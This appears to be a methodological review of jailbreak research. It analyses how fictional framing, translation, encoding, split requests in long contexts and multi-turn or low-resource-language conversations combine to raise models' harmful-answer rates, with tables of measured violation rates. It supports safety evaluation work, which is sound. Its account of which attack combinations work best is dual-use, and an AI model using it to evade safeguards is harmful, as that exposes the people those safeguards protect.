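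Whether adding fictional framing to another transformation seems to help depends heavily on which of the two the pair is compared with. When fictional framing came after false premises, faulty justification, claimed privileges or translation, the pair had a higher violation rate than the weaker transformation alone. On GPT-4 Turbo, for instance, claimed privileges alone had a violation rate of 2.8%, and adding a story raised it. But the pair's rate was still below the 46.6% that the story reached alone, so combining the two made the story less effective.

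Order also mattered. Chains that began with fictional framing generally did worse than fictional framing alone, and Bugnot and colleagues found that reversing the order to put fictional framing first lowered the rate further. They call fictional framing an "amplifier", although it does best alone. They also give fictional framing followed by false premises as an example of synergy, which is hard to reconcile with their finding about chains that begin with fictional framing.

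An ordinary four-cell table has a single cell for both shifts combined, so it doesn't show the order in which they were applied. Applying the same two transformations in the opposite order can produce a different prompt. A tester who reports a single rate for "fiction and translation" needs to state which came first, or average the two orders.

### From the better part to the sum

A superadditive pair normally also beats its better part, so the 5% to 14% can serve as an upper limit on the share of scored pairs that are superadditive if the plain-request rate is low enough.

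The interaction contrast shows how low it has to be. If a pair fails the validity criterion, its rate p11 is no higher than the larger of p10 and p01. Subtracting both single rates from p11 then leaves at most minus the smaller one, so

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 ≤ p00 − min(p10, p01)

If the plain-request rate p00 is no higher than the weaker transformation's rate, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so a failed pair can't be superadditive. If p00 is higher, a failed pair might be superadditive, but by no more than p00.

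Bugnot and colleagues give no violation rate for plain requests, which they assume the models reliably block. As a rough guide, *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) reports a rate of 1.5% for 200 unmodified AdvBench requests, although the figure appears to be for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. If the rate was similar for the models here, a failed pair could still have a positive interaction, but of no more than 1.5 points. This possibility matters mainly for transformations such as obfuscation, whose own rates were close to zero.

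The pairs that passed may still fall well short of the sum. These are the thresholds for the three pairs that succeeded on two models:

| Transformation before worked examples | Model | Better single rate | Sum of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | deepseek-chat | 16.3% | 24.0% |
| False premises | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 28.3% |
| Faulty justification | deepseek-chat | 14.4% | 22.1% |
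| Faulty justification | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.2% | 31.4% |
| Translation | deepseek-chat | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Translation | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.4% | 43.6% |

For example, translation followed by worked examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo could pass with a rate of 25% and still be subadditive by more than 15 points.

### Language and encoding combined with framing

By the same arithmetic, translation followed by fictional framing was subadditive on all three models on these figures. The combination had a lower rate than fictional framing alone on each model, so it fell short of the sum of the two single rates by at least 24.4 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 6.2 on deepseek-chat and 4.4 on GPT-4 Turbo. A plain-request rate of 1.5% would reduce each gap by 1.5 points but not eliminate it.

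This may not hold for every language. The rewriting model chose a language at random for each translation, so the rate is an average over all of them. A single language can differ strongly from the rest. For example, one attack on GPT-4o in Bengali had an interaction contrast of 63 points.

For encoding, Bugnot and colleagues report whether the violation rate rose or fell when encryption was added after false premises. It fell on deepseek-chat and GPT-4 Turbo. On deepseek-chat, encryption alone had reached 4.0%, so the pair was subadditive unless the plain-request rate was higher than that. On GPT-4 Turbo, encryption alone reached only 0.4%, which is too close to zero to determine the sign of the interaction. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the pair's rate was higher than the 9.1% for false premises alone, but not necessarily higher than the 17.6% for encryption alone.

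An encoding can also cancel a framing's effect by making the request unreadable. When Wei and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, two framing instructions each had a violation rate of 28% alone. A combination of framings and an encoding had a rate of 3%, and the other 97% of answers were unclear.

### Different requests on each side of the comparison

Bugnot and colleagues calculated each pair's violation rate only over the prompts in which both transformations survived, but calculated the rates for single transformations over all 520 prompts. The pair and single rates therefore cover different sets of requests, and survival may depend on the request. A long, specific request might lose its translation more often than a short one, and might also be less likely to be answered.

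Suppose, for example, that a transformation alone has a violation rate of 10% over all 520 requests but 20% over the 200 requests on which a certain pair survives, because those requests are milder. If the pair's rate on those 200 is 15%, the pair appears to beat the single transformation by 5 points, but it does 5 points worse when both are measured on those 200. The bias could equally hide a real gain. It also affects the bound on superadditivity, because the single rates in the formula should come from the same requests as p11.

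Bugnot and colleagues acknowledge the risk of selection bias. Dropping the pairs with few surviving prompts makes the rates less noisy, but the single and pair rates still cover different sets of requests. To match the requests, the researchers would need to recalculate the single rates for each pair, using only the requests on which that pair survived. Some of the combinations in the dropped half might also be strongly superadditive if a tester built them in a way that preserved both changes.

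Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) avoided these problems in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They divided role-play prompts into three fixed pieces of text: a persona, a scenario and a set of closing instructions. They then tested all eight combinations, including the plain request. Because the text is fixed, no piece can be lost in rewriting, and every cell contains the same harmful requests. They tested three model families, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and recorded refusals and harmful answers separately. They found that a piece with little effect alone could have a substantial effect when combined with others.

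## Split-up requests in long contexts

While Chowdhury and colleagues combined pieces of a single role-play framing, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, varied two quite different things, how explicit a prompt's harmful aim was and how much irrelevant text surrounded it. They tested every combination on 15 models with the same 100 AdvBench requests, so readers can fill in all four cells for each model.

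### What the two shifts change

The unsplit prompts contain the harmful request word for word, while the split prompts contain only fragments that each give part of the aim, and the model has to join them. Fu and colleagues used three structures. *Single-hop* prompts have two fragments that fit together directly, and *chain* prompts have three, each building on the one before. *Multi-hop* prompts have four, two of which hint at an idea that the model must work out before it can connect the rest.

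One language model wrote the fragments and another checked them. No fragment in any of the 300 sets stated the whole request, and in 295 sets the fragments together implied it. But 54% of the sets had at least one fragment with some sign of harm, so a model could detect possible harm without combining the fragments.

To vary context length, Fu and colleagues added either no text (0k) or 16,000 or 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from unrelated books. They inserted the request or its fragments at random points in the added text. Every prompt ends with the same neutral question about the inserted material, even when the request is stated outright.

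Splitting a request changes its content as well as its layout. Fu and colleagues told the model that wrote the fragments to divide up the content, so the fragments often contain parts of the answer, whereas a stated request only asks for it. A model that receives fragments therefore needs less knowledge of its own, and no sentence in its input asks for anything harmful. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences from the effect of having to join the pieces.

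A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which meant the answer fully carried out the harmful request, counted as a violation. An answer that contained prohibited content but didn't directly fulfil the request got a 4 and counted as safe. The *safety ratio* is the share of answers that scored below 5, not the share that were refusals. A drop in the safety ratio therefore equals the rise in the violation rate.

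### The interaction on each model

All 15 models had a safety ratio of 100% when the request was stated outright with no added text. The table gives the results for multi-hop fragments alone, 64k tokens alone, and both together. The excess loss is the loss under both shifts minus the sum of the losses under each shift alone, which is the interaction contrast in violation rates.

| Model | Split only | Long only | Both | Excess loss (points) |
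|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 93% | 98% | 37% | +54 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 86% | 99% | 40% | +45 |
| Claude-sonnet-4.5 | 84% | 100% | 42% | +42 |
| Claude-haiku-4.5 | 74% | 100% | 56% | +18 |
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 100% | 52% | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 100% | 78% | +14 |
| Minimax-m2 | 72% | 100% | 58% | +14 |
| Gemini-3-pro | 28% | 96% | 11% | +13 |
| Kimi-k2-thinking | 51% | 99% | 44% | +6 |
| Deepseek-v3.2 | 29% | 92% | 19% | +2 |
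| GPT-4o-mini | 32% | 97% | 32% | −3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 91% | 13% | −5 |
| Qwen3-next-80b-thinking | 29% | 100% | 64% | −35 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 9% | 91% | 36% | −36 |
| Gemini-3-flash | 18% | 55% | 14% | −41 |
| **Average** | **52%** | **95%** | **40%** | **+7** |

On GPT-oss-120b, splitting the request lowers safety by 7 points and lengthening the context lowers it by 2, but doing both lowers it by 63. Someone who tested each change separately would expect a combined loss of 9 points and conclude that the model was fairly robust. Similarly, adding text doesn't change Claude-sonnet-4.5's safety on stated requests, but it halves the model's safety ratio on split ones.

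Gemini-3-flash has the most negative result, mainly because it has so little safety left to lose. Separately, the two shifts lower its safety ratio by 82 and 45 points, which add up to 127. Even a safety ratio of zero with the shifts combined would have given an excess of −27. Multiplying the separate safety ratios predicts 18% × 55% = 9.9%, close to the actual 14%, so the two shifts look roughly independent on a multiplicative scale.

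Splitting the request cut Qwen3-next-80b-thinking's safety ratio to 29%, and adding 64k tokens then raised it to 64%. A lack of room to fall further can't explain that rise. Added text also raised safety on split requests for Gemini-2.5-flash, from 9% to 36%, but lowered it on stated requests from 100% to 91%. Because the direction of the effect reverses, this is a crossover interaction, which no change of scale can remove.

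Ten of the 15 models lose more under the combined shifts than the sum of their separate losses. With 100 requests per cell, the standard error of each contrast is about 5 to 7 points if the cells are treated as independent, so the four results between −5 and +6 could easily be zero. Of the other 11 models, the shifts clearly reinforce each other on eight and clearly don't on three. Using the multiplicative prediction for safety ratios changes the sign of the contrast only for GPT-4.1, where it was already near zero.

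The average excess loss is 7 points, but only Kimi-k2-thinking and Deepseek-v3.2 come within 5 points of that figure. With a different set of models, the average could easily have been zero or 20. This average is also a poor guide to newer models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all replaced their models in the table.

### Other structures, lengths and requests

The average excess loss at 64k tokens is 10 points for single-hop fragments and 8 for chains, both close to the multi-hop figure. GPT-oss-120b has a large excess in all three structures (45, 49 and 54 points). Other models are less consistent. Claude-haiku-4.5 has an excess of +2 with single-hop fragments, −9 with chains and +18 with multi-hop, so a tester who tried only one structure could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

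The multi-hop excess also depends on context length. From 16k to 64k tokens, it falls from 25 to 14 points on GPT-5.2 and from 26 to 16 on GPT-5.1, but grows from 44 to 54 on GPT-oss-120b. A test that uses only one long context length can therefore miss the length where the excess is largest.

Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment on three models with all 520 AdvBench requests, including the original 100. The multi-hop excess was 49 points on GPT-oss-120b, 42 on GPT-oss-20b and 12 on Minimax-m2, all within 5 points of the first results. With 100 requests from HarmBench, another public collection, the excess was 35 points on GPT-oss-20b and 22 on GPT-oss-120b, less than half the larger model's AdvBench figure. Generating new fragments with a different language model changed the excess on GPT-oss-20b only slightly, from 45 points to 41.

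The average interaction is also unlikely to be due to the particular requests chosen. Fu and colleagues resampled the 100 requests and averaged over all models and all three structures. The gap in safety between stated and split requests was 44.4 points with no added text (95% interval 40.4 to 48.4) and 52.6 points at 64k tokens (49.2 to 56.1). The average interaction is the difference between those gaps, about 8 points. The two intervals don't overlap, but Fu and colleagues caution that they don't by themselves establish an increase.

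### Could the models have lost the fragments?

Information is harder to find in long texts, and a model that overlooks a fragment may not realise what the prompt is about. But it also can't easily carry out the harmful aim, so poor retrieval should make a model look safer under this scoring rule. Poor retrieval therefore can't be the main reason GPT-oss-120b gave so many more fully harmful answers in long contexts, though it could explain why Qwen3-next-80b-thinking gave fewer.

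To test retrieval, Fu and colleagues split harmless aims in the same ways and checked whether the model could put them back together. GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini-3-flash succeeded 95% to 100% of the time in every split condition. At 64k tokens, GPT-oss-20b put together every harmless multi-hop aim, but its safety ratio on harmful ones was 40%. All the accuracies are multiples of 5%, so each may come from as few as 20 prompts. With 20 prompts, even a perfect score would be compatible with a true success rate of about 86%.

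These results are good evidence that the three models could usually find and join the fragments. The control is missing for the two models that became safer with added text, where it would help most. If Qwen3-next-80b-thinking could still piece together nearly all of the harmless aims at 64k tokens, the added text probably did make it more cautious, but if it failed on a third of them, much of its apparent recovery could be due to confusion.

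Oddly, GPT-oss-20b got only 75% of the harmless prompts right at 64k tokens when the aim was stated outright, fewer than when it was split up. It may also have missed some harmful requests that were stated outright, which would make the long-only cell look too safe. This would barely change the interaction, though, because the violation rate in that cell was 1%. If the model missed a quarter of the requests, the rate among those it found would be only about 1.3%.

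The safety ratio of GPT-oss-120b was about the same whether Fu and colleagues put the fragments near the start, in the early middle, in the late middle or near the end of the text. Models are often worse at using information in the middle of a long text, so this is further evidence against a simple retrieval failure, at least for that model.

The distance between fragments mattered more. GPT-oss-120b had an average safety ratio of 91% with no added text, where the fragments are always adjacent. With 16k tokens of added text, the ratio was 79% when the fragments were adjacent and 58% when they were scattered. The extra text therefore accounted for about 12 points of the 33-point drop, and scattering the fragments for about 21. On GPT-oss-20b, scattering lowered the ratio by only about 3 points. Increasing the length in the main experiment thus both adds text and scatters the fragments, and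 the relative importance of these two changes depends on the model.

One possible explanation is that signs of harm become harder to notice as they make up less of the text. *LongGuard* (2026) found this in guard models, which check text for harmful content. Their detection rate for unsafe content fell from 76% to 25% as harmless filler extended the text from about 250 to 32,000 tokens. When the researchers repeated the unsafe passage instead of adding filler, the rate at 32,000 tokens was 42 percentage points higher. Chat models may also miss scattered fragments for this reason, but the models that Fu and colleagues tested still handled most explicit requests safely in equally long texts. For dilution to explain the difference, it would have to affect weak signs of harm much more than explicit requests.

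A change to the instructions provides more direct evidence that recognising harm is the weak point. Fu and colleagues added a general instruction to consider whether the combined information could cause harm. In multi-hop prompts at 64k tokens, this raised the safety ratio from 40% to 95% on GPT-oss-20b and from 13% to 67% on GPT-4.1. The instruction doesn't help a model find fragments, so GPT-oss-20b must have been able to identify most of the harmful aims when prompted to look for them. The instruction also made the model more cautious in general, raising refusals of harmless but sensitive requests from 4.7% to 11.7%.

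### More time to reason

Several of the models can write out more or less reasoning before answering. For GPT-oss-120b, the average safety ratio for split requests at 64k tokens rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. With no added text, the ratio was 91% at medium effort and 92% at high.

More reasoning therefore shrinks the interaction as well as the violation rate. At medium effort, which matches the main results for this model, adding 64k tokens reduced safety on split requests by 51 points. At high effort, the reduction was 29 points. Fu and colleagues don't give separate results for stated requests at high effort, but if added text still reduces safety on those by 2 points, the excess loss falls from 49 points to 27. A developer could change the size of the interaction considerably by changing the reasoning effort.

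The written reasoning gives some idea of why. Fu and colleagues classified 900 answers from GPT-oss-20b to split requests at 16k tokens. The share in which the reasoning joined the fragments but didn't recognise the aim as harmful fell from 73% at low effort to 13% at high effort. The share that recognised the danger and gave a warning but complied anyway fell less, from 20% to 10%, so at high effort the two failures were almost equally common.

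Some of the improvement may also come from the strict scoring rule. In an example from the paper, GPT-oss-20b gives a fully harmful answer at low effort, a partly harmful one with a caution at medium effort, and a refusal at high effort. The medium-effort answer gets a 4 and counts as safe. If longer reasoning turns many 5s into 4s, the safety ratio will rise faster than the refusal rate. The full distribution of scores would show how often that happens.

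The rule could also understate the interaction, because long contexts might make answers less complete and so turn violations into 4s in the cell where both shifts are present. Three judge models gave the same score about 96% of the time on answers from four of the tested models, so the results probably don't depend on which judge Fu and colleagues used, but they may still depend on the cut-off. *MT-JailBench* (2026) compared published attack methods under their own judges and under a stricter rule that required three judges to agree. Success rates fell most for methods whose original judges gave only yes-or-no verdicts and readily counted attacks as successful.

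### Encoded requests in long conversations

These experiments are the closest measured case to an encoded request deep in a long conversation. In both cases, the model has to recover a hidden harmful aim from a long input. But in the experiments, the fragments are in ordinary English and the whole prompt is in one message. Decoding a cipher is a different skill from joining facts, so a model that can do one may fail at the other.

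A book also differs from a long conversation, in which earlier messages can push towards the harmful request and the model's own earlier answers stay in view. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) simulated a user who kept pressing, and the share of safe answers fell from nearly 100% in the opening turns to about 45% by the eleventh. Adding books lowered safety on stated requests by only 5 points on average.

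Even the effect of a long text alone varies by model and type of text. In *When Refusals Fail* (2025), GPT-5 agents kept refusing at a very high rate as the researchers added padding, while another agent refused slightly less often at first and then more often as it neared its length limit. *LongSafety* (2025) used context related to the harmful topic. Safety declined steadily with length on the Llama 3.1 models, but on GPT-4o it dropped sharply with the first short piece of context and then stayed about level.

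No published study seems to have tested all four combinations of plain or encoded requests in short or long conversations. *SoK* (2026), a review of 45 multi-turn attack methods, found that researchers rarely separate the length of a conversation from the way the attacker arranges the request within it. Researchers would have to separate these two factors before running such a test.

The nearest attempt is by Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*. They disguised harmful requests by word substitution and sent each one either in a single message or cut into pieces over several messages. They also varied whether the model had to answer in a simple letter cipher. People labelled the answers from eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all long superseded. The violation rates were:

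| | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| **All answers** | | |
| Ordinary answer | 21.7% | 24.5% |
| Encoded answer | 20.2% | 23.7% |
| **Requests the model understood** | | |
| Ordinary answer | 22.9% | 26.7% |
| Encoded answer | 38.6% | 54.1% |

Over all answers, the interaction contrast is 23.7 − 20.2 − 24.5 + 21.7 = 0.7 points, which is practically zero. Among the requests that the models understood, it is 54.1 − 38.6 − 26.7 + 22.9 = 11.7 points. This could mean that the two shifts reinforce each other once a model can follow them, which would be worrying because newer models follow ciphers much better.

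The evidence for that reading is weak. If the models understood every request they answered harmfully, the table implies that they understood over 90% of requests with ordinary answers but only about half of those with encoded ones. The bottom half of the table therefore compares different requests and a different mix of models. Claude 3 Opus understood 87% of the multi-message prompts, and GPT-3.5 only 17%. The sample is also small. If the 382 labelled cases were split evenly between the two answer formats, the standard error would be about 6 points for the first contrast and 9 for the second.

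The design also leaves out plain requests, using word substitution in every cell because requests without it almost never succeeded in early trials. The contrast therefore measures the effect of adding a second encoding to an already encoded request. Splitting one prompt into pieces produces several turns but not a long conversation.

Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* and broke the results down by model. With encoded answers, sending the request over several messages raised the violation rate from 26% to 40% on Claude 3 Sonnet, from 10% to 21% on Claude 3 Opus and from 42% to 48% on a preview version of GPT-4. It lowered the rate from 40% to 27% on Claude 3 Haiku and from 48% to 43% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Any answer with a harm score above zero counted as a violation, a far looser rule than Fu and colleagues used.

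That breakdown has no cells with ordinary English answers, so it can't be used to calculate the interaction between encoding and turns either. It does show that the effect of using several messages depends on the answer format. When the models had to answer in Welsh instead of a cipher, using several messages lowered the violation rate on all five, with GPT-4's rate falling from 58% to 4%. The effect of using several messages was 14 to 60 points more favourable to the attacker with the cipher than with Welsh.

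A proper test of encoding and length would need harmless controls for every combination of the two, such as the 100 requests that Zhang and colleagues matched by theme to their 100 harmful ones. It would also have to keep the encoding from changing the length. One of the three encodings that Zhang and colleagues tried roughly doubles the number of characters, so applying it to a whole conversation would also make the conversation longer.

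## Multi-turn conversations in four African languages

When Broomfield and colleagues made older models answer in Welsh, spreading a request over several messages lowered the violation rate. Marx and Dunaiski held whole conversations in low-resource languages, comparing Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu with English on seven commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

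### The requests and the conversations

The single requests came from MultiJail, a public collection of 315 harmful prompts. The conversations came from a separate collection of 537, in which human testers had already drawn a harmful answer from a model. Marx and Dunaiski translated both with Google Translate, translated the results back into English and kept only the items that still closely matched the original wording. That left 47 single requests and 55 conversations.

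A program then sent the human messages in each conversation one at a time. The messages were fixed in advance, so they did not depend on the model's replies.

Translation alone achieved little. DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to 17.4% of single requests in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili, and no other model exceeded 10% in any language. Conversations had far higher violation rates, but the highest average was in English. The last two columns give the results of a second experiment, in which native speakers held the conversations themselves:

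| Language | Scripted: range across models | Scripted: average | Native speakers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% to 83.6% | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% to 78.2% | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% to 70.9% | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 |
| isiZulu | 21.8% to 58.2% | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 21.8% to 58.2% | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 |

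(The text of the paper gives other figures for the isiZulu gain, but 12.65 points is the difference between the two rates in its results table.)

### How a poor translation can look like safety

If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, a model can look safer without refusing anything. Marx and Dunaiski think this happened in isiXhosa and isiZulu, where the models gave more unrelated and garbled answers than in the other languages.

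Their quality filter could not rule it out, because it used a separate threshold for each language, one standard deviation above that language's average. An isiXhosa prompt could pass with a lower score than the average Afrikaans prompt. They also report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and violation rates. Correlations that high probably come from averages for each language, which would leave very few data points. The languages with the worst translations also have the least text online, so the models may have understood those languages less well.

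Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, provide evidence that comprehension matters even when the translation is good. Native speakers corrected their prompts in seven African languages, including Kiswahili and isiXhosa. On 100 translated requests, Claude Sonnet 5 behaved very differently in the two languages:

| Language | Refused | Off target | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96% | 3% | 1% |
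| Kiswahili | 87% | 8% | 5% |
| isiXhosa | 47% | 44% | 9% |

A tester who looked only at the last column would miss that the model refused half as often in isiXhosa as in English. Some off-target answers could become harmful as models improve. On one set of Amharic prompts, off-target answers fell from 50% on Grok-3 to 27% on Grok-4.3, while the violation rate rose from 13% to 18%. But better understanding doesn't always lead to more harm. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the African-language prompts, off-target answers became less common, while violations rose for some model-language pairs and fell for others.

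Translation quality also seems to matter less in other datasets. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 configurations of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models on single requests in ten languages. Once each language's average effect was accounted for, translation quality explained only about 1% of the remaining differences between prompts. If every translation into a language was mediocre, that language's average could still be misleading, so this result doesn't settle the matter for isiZulu or isiXhosa.

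A model can have a low violation rate outside English without misunderstanding the requests. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the violation rate was highest in English. The Grok models showed this pattern most strongly, and only 2.2% of their answers suggested that they had misunderstood the request. Mistranslation can also make a model look less safe. Among the prompts that seemed unusually dangerous in translation, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found one in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". The judge may have judged a willing answer to this harmless question to be harmful.

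### What the native speakers changed

In the second experiment, native speakers corrected the machine translation of the first message and then continued the conversation. They could see the first five messages of the English original, but Marx and Dunaiski told them to adapt to the model's replies. They had up to ten messages to get a harmful answer. The average violation rate across all conversations rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

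The English results weaken that conclusion. English needed no translation, yet its violation rate rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa, isiZulu or Kiswahili. Only Afrikaans had a larger increase, about 5 points more than English. The odds of a violation also rose more in English, by a factor of 2.8, compared with about 1.7 in isiZulu and 1.6 in isiXhosa, so the choice of scale doesn't explain the difference. Better translation may have helped, but these results can't separate its effect from that of a person changing tactics after a refusal.

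The two experiments also used different models. The scripted averages cover all seven models, while the native speakers tested only GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The speakers also judged their own conversations and could stop as soon as they thought they had succeeded. Part of the rise in the overall average comes from the mix of languages, since giving all five languages equal weight lowers the native-speaker average from 75.8% to 72.1%.

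Individual skill made a large difference. Violation rates for three isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%, so at least one elicited violations much less often than the script did (49%). In isiXhosa, the range was 37% to 74%. Kiswahili had only one speaker, who held 30 conversations. That gives a standard error of about 9 points, so the 1-point gain over the script is almost no evidence about whether native speakers do better in Kiswahili.

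### Significant in one test but not in the other

Language had no significant effect on harmful answers in single requests (p = 0.089), but it did in scripted conversations (p < 0.001). These results don't establish an interaction, in which language would matter more in a conversation, because neither test compares the two effects.

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, a guide to teaching statistics, illustrates the mistake with two drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. One adds 25 seconds and the other adds 10, each with a standard error of 10, so only the first effect is significant. But the difference between the drugs is 15 seconds with a standard error of about 14, so the experiment provides little evidence that one works better.

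The error can cause frequent false alarms. Suppose two groups respond identically to a treatment, and each group's test has a 50% chance of detecting the response. Exactly one of the two tests will then be significant in half of all experiments. *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups* also puts the maximum false-positive rate for two groups at 50%. The error is also common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who needed to test whether a treatment affected the sexes differently ran the correct test only 29% of the time.

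Comparing p-values also hides the direction of the effect in Marx and Dunaiski's results. In single requests, English had the lowest violation rate on every model, so translation tended to raise the rate. In scripted conversations, translation lowered the average rate by 3 points in Afrikaans, 10 in Kiswahili, 24 in isiZulu and 27 in isiXhosa. The interaction contrast is the change in conversations minus the change in single requests, so in each language it must be below zero by at least the size of the drop in conversations. Taken at face value, the two shifts are subadditive, and translation raises the violation rate in single requests but lowers it in conversations.

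The gaps for isiZulu and isiXhosa are too large to attribute to chance, but they may have little to do with an interaction between language and conversation length. The single requests and the conversations covered different topics, and language could greatly affect results on one set of topics but not the other, whatever the length of the exchange.

The way the conversations were chosen also inflates the English violation rate. In a hypothetical example, half of all conversations succeed in English and half, independently, succeed in Kiswahili. Keeping only the English successes would give violation rates of 100% in English and 50% in Kiswahili, although the model is equally safe in both. The real bias is smaller, since the chosen conversations succeeded only 73% of the time in English on these seven models. But it affects only the conversations, so it lowers the contrast.

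The scripts add to this bias because each message was written in response to an English reply from another model. If a model's reply in isiXhosa takes the conversation in a different direction, the next scripted message may no longer make sense.

### The same openings in seven languages

Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, came closer to a matched test and got the opposite sign. They gave six models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2, the same opening messages in seven languages. Another model wrote four follow-up messages for each conversation in English, taking the replies into account, and a program translated them. These are the average violation rates, with the interaction contrasts they imply:

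| Language | First turn | By the fifth turn | Contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 23.6% | 40.9% | |
| Spanish | 22.8% | 44.7% | +4.6 |
| French | 24.4% | 48.5% | +6.8 |
| German | 27.7% | 53.0% | +8.0 |
| Arabic | 34.3% | 59.0% | +7.4 |
| Hindi | 38.3% | 65.8% | +10.2 |
| Japanese | 42.2% | 71.1% | +11.6 |

Singhania and colleagues say that the increases from translation and longer conversations are additive, but the combined violation rates are higher than the sums. For Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, multiplying the violation rates predicts 59%, 66% and 73%, very close to the actual figures. For the three European languages, the actual rates are about 5 or 6 percentage points higher than multiplication predicts.

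A conversation counted as a violation if any answer so far had been harmful, so the longer condition gave the model more chances to fail. The follow-ups depended on the model's replies, so they also differed between languages. The contrast therefore measures how language interacts with a persistent, adaptive questioner, not just with length. All six models date from 2024, and none of the languages has as little training text as isiZulu or isiXhosa.

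This study also compared human and machine translations of the same MultiJail prompts, using only the first turn. The violation rates differed by less than 5 points in all four languages. Machine translation lowered the rate most in Bengali, which has the least training text of the four. This fits the idea that poor translation can hide violations, but the effect is much smaller than the gaps between English and isiZulu or isiXhosa in the scripted conversations.

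On somewhat newer models, language had no consistent effect. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The study used the same harmful tasks in English and six other languages, and estimated how much easier or harder each language made it to obtain a violation by comparing only versions of the same task. Of the 18 comparisons with English, three showed a clearly higher risk, all on Gemini 3 Flash, and two showed a clearly lower risk, both on Qwen3-Next.

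Talokar and colleagues also gave the models harmless tasks. Average scores stayed between 70% and 79% in every language, so poor task performance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect of language. But their single-turn test used one direct request, while the multi-turn test allowed up to ten different strategies. Comparing the two would again mix the effect of conversation length with the effect of extra attempts.

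### What a matched version would need

A tester could test the harmful goal behind each conversation in four ways: one English message, one Kiswahili message, an English conversation and a Kiswahili conversation. The tester should either choose the conversations without checking whether they succeed in English or write half of them in Kiswahili first. All four conditions need the same models and the same number of chances to produce a violation. If a person adapts the messages to the model's replies in one language, a person should do so in the other.

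Native speakers should prepare the translations before testing begins. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) repeats part of the test with a different translator as a check, and uses native-speaking annotators who don't know which condition an answer came from. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checks whether results change when the judge reads text translated back into English, which helps separate errors in judging from differences in the model's behaviour. Harmless conversations in both languages would show whether the model can still follow what it is asked.

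The tester can then calculate the interaction contrast for each goal and test the average directly. Fifty-five goals would probably be too few on a single model. If the individual contrasts had a standard deviation of 0.8, the average would have a standard error of about 11 points, nearly as large as the biggest contrast in Singhania and colleagues' results.

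## Role-play, persuasion and structured formats in other languages

A framing fits into a single message, so researchers can test it in several languages without holding long conversations. The earliest such results come from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), whose *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* introduced MultiJail, the collection Marx and Dunaiski used for their single requests. Native speakers translated its 315 harmful requests from English into nine other languages, including Chinese and Javanese. The team sent the requests to ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and GPT-4, both long superseded, with and without a framing that combined role-play with explicit instructions to comply. This framing was the most popular on a website where users shared and voted on such prompts.

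### A role-play framing in nine languages

These are the violation rates, with the average over the nine languages in the last two rows of cells:

| | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Framed request, English | 72.06% | 28.25% |
| Plain request, other languages | 10.19% | 5.96% |
| Framed request, other languages | 80.92% | 40.71% |
| **Interaction contrast (points)** | **−0.70** | **+7.45** |

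Deng and colleagues' results give modest evidence that translation reinforces the framing on GPT-4, but not on ChatGPT. They conclude that other languages boost the framing because translation raised its violation rate by 12.5 points on GPT-4 and 8.9 on ChatGPT. But translation also raised the rate for plain requests, by 5.0 points on GPT-4 and 9.6 on ChatGPT, so on ChatGPT the two effects simply add up. The standard error of the GPT-4 contrast is roughly 3 to 4 points, depending on how strongly the answers to the same request agree across languages. The GPT-4 finding also depends on measuring effects in percentage points, since adding them in log-odds predicts a combined rate of 72%, far above the actual 41%.

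The languages differ in ways the averages don't show. In Bengali, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 28.25% of plain requests and 83.17% of framed ones. Adding the separate effects of language and framing predicts 99.7% for framed requests, so the contrast was −16.5 points. Because the prediction was so close to 100%, the observed rate could hardly have exceeded it, even if the two effects reinforced each other. For GPT-4, the contrast in Bengali was −1.6 points.

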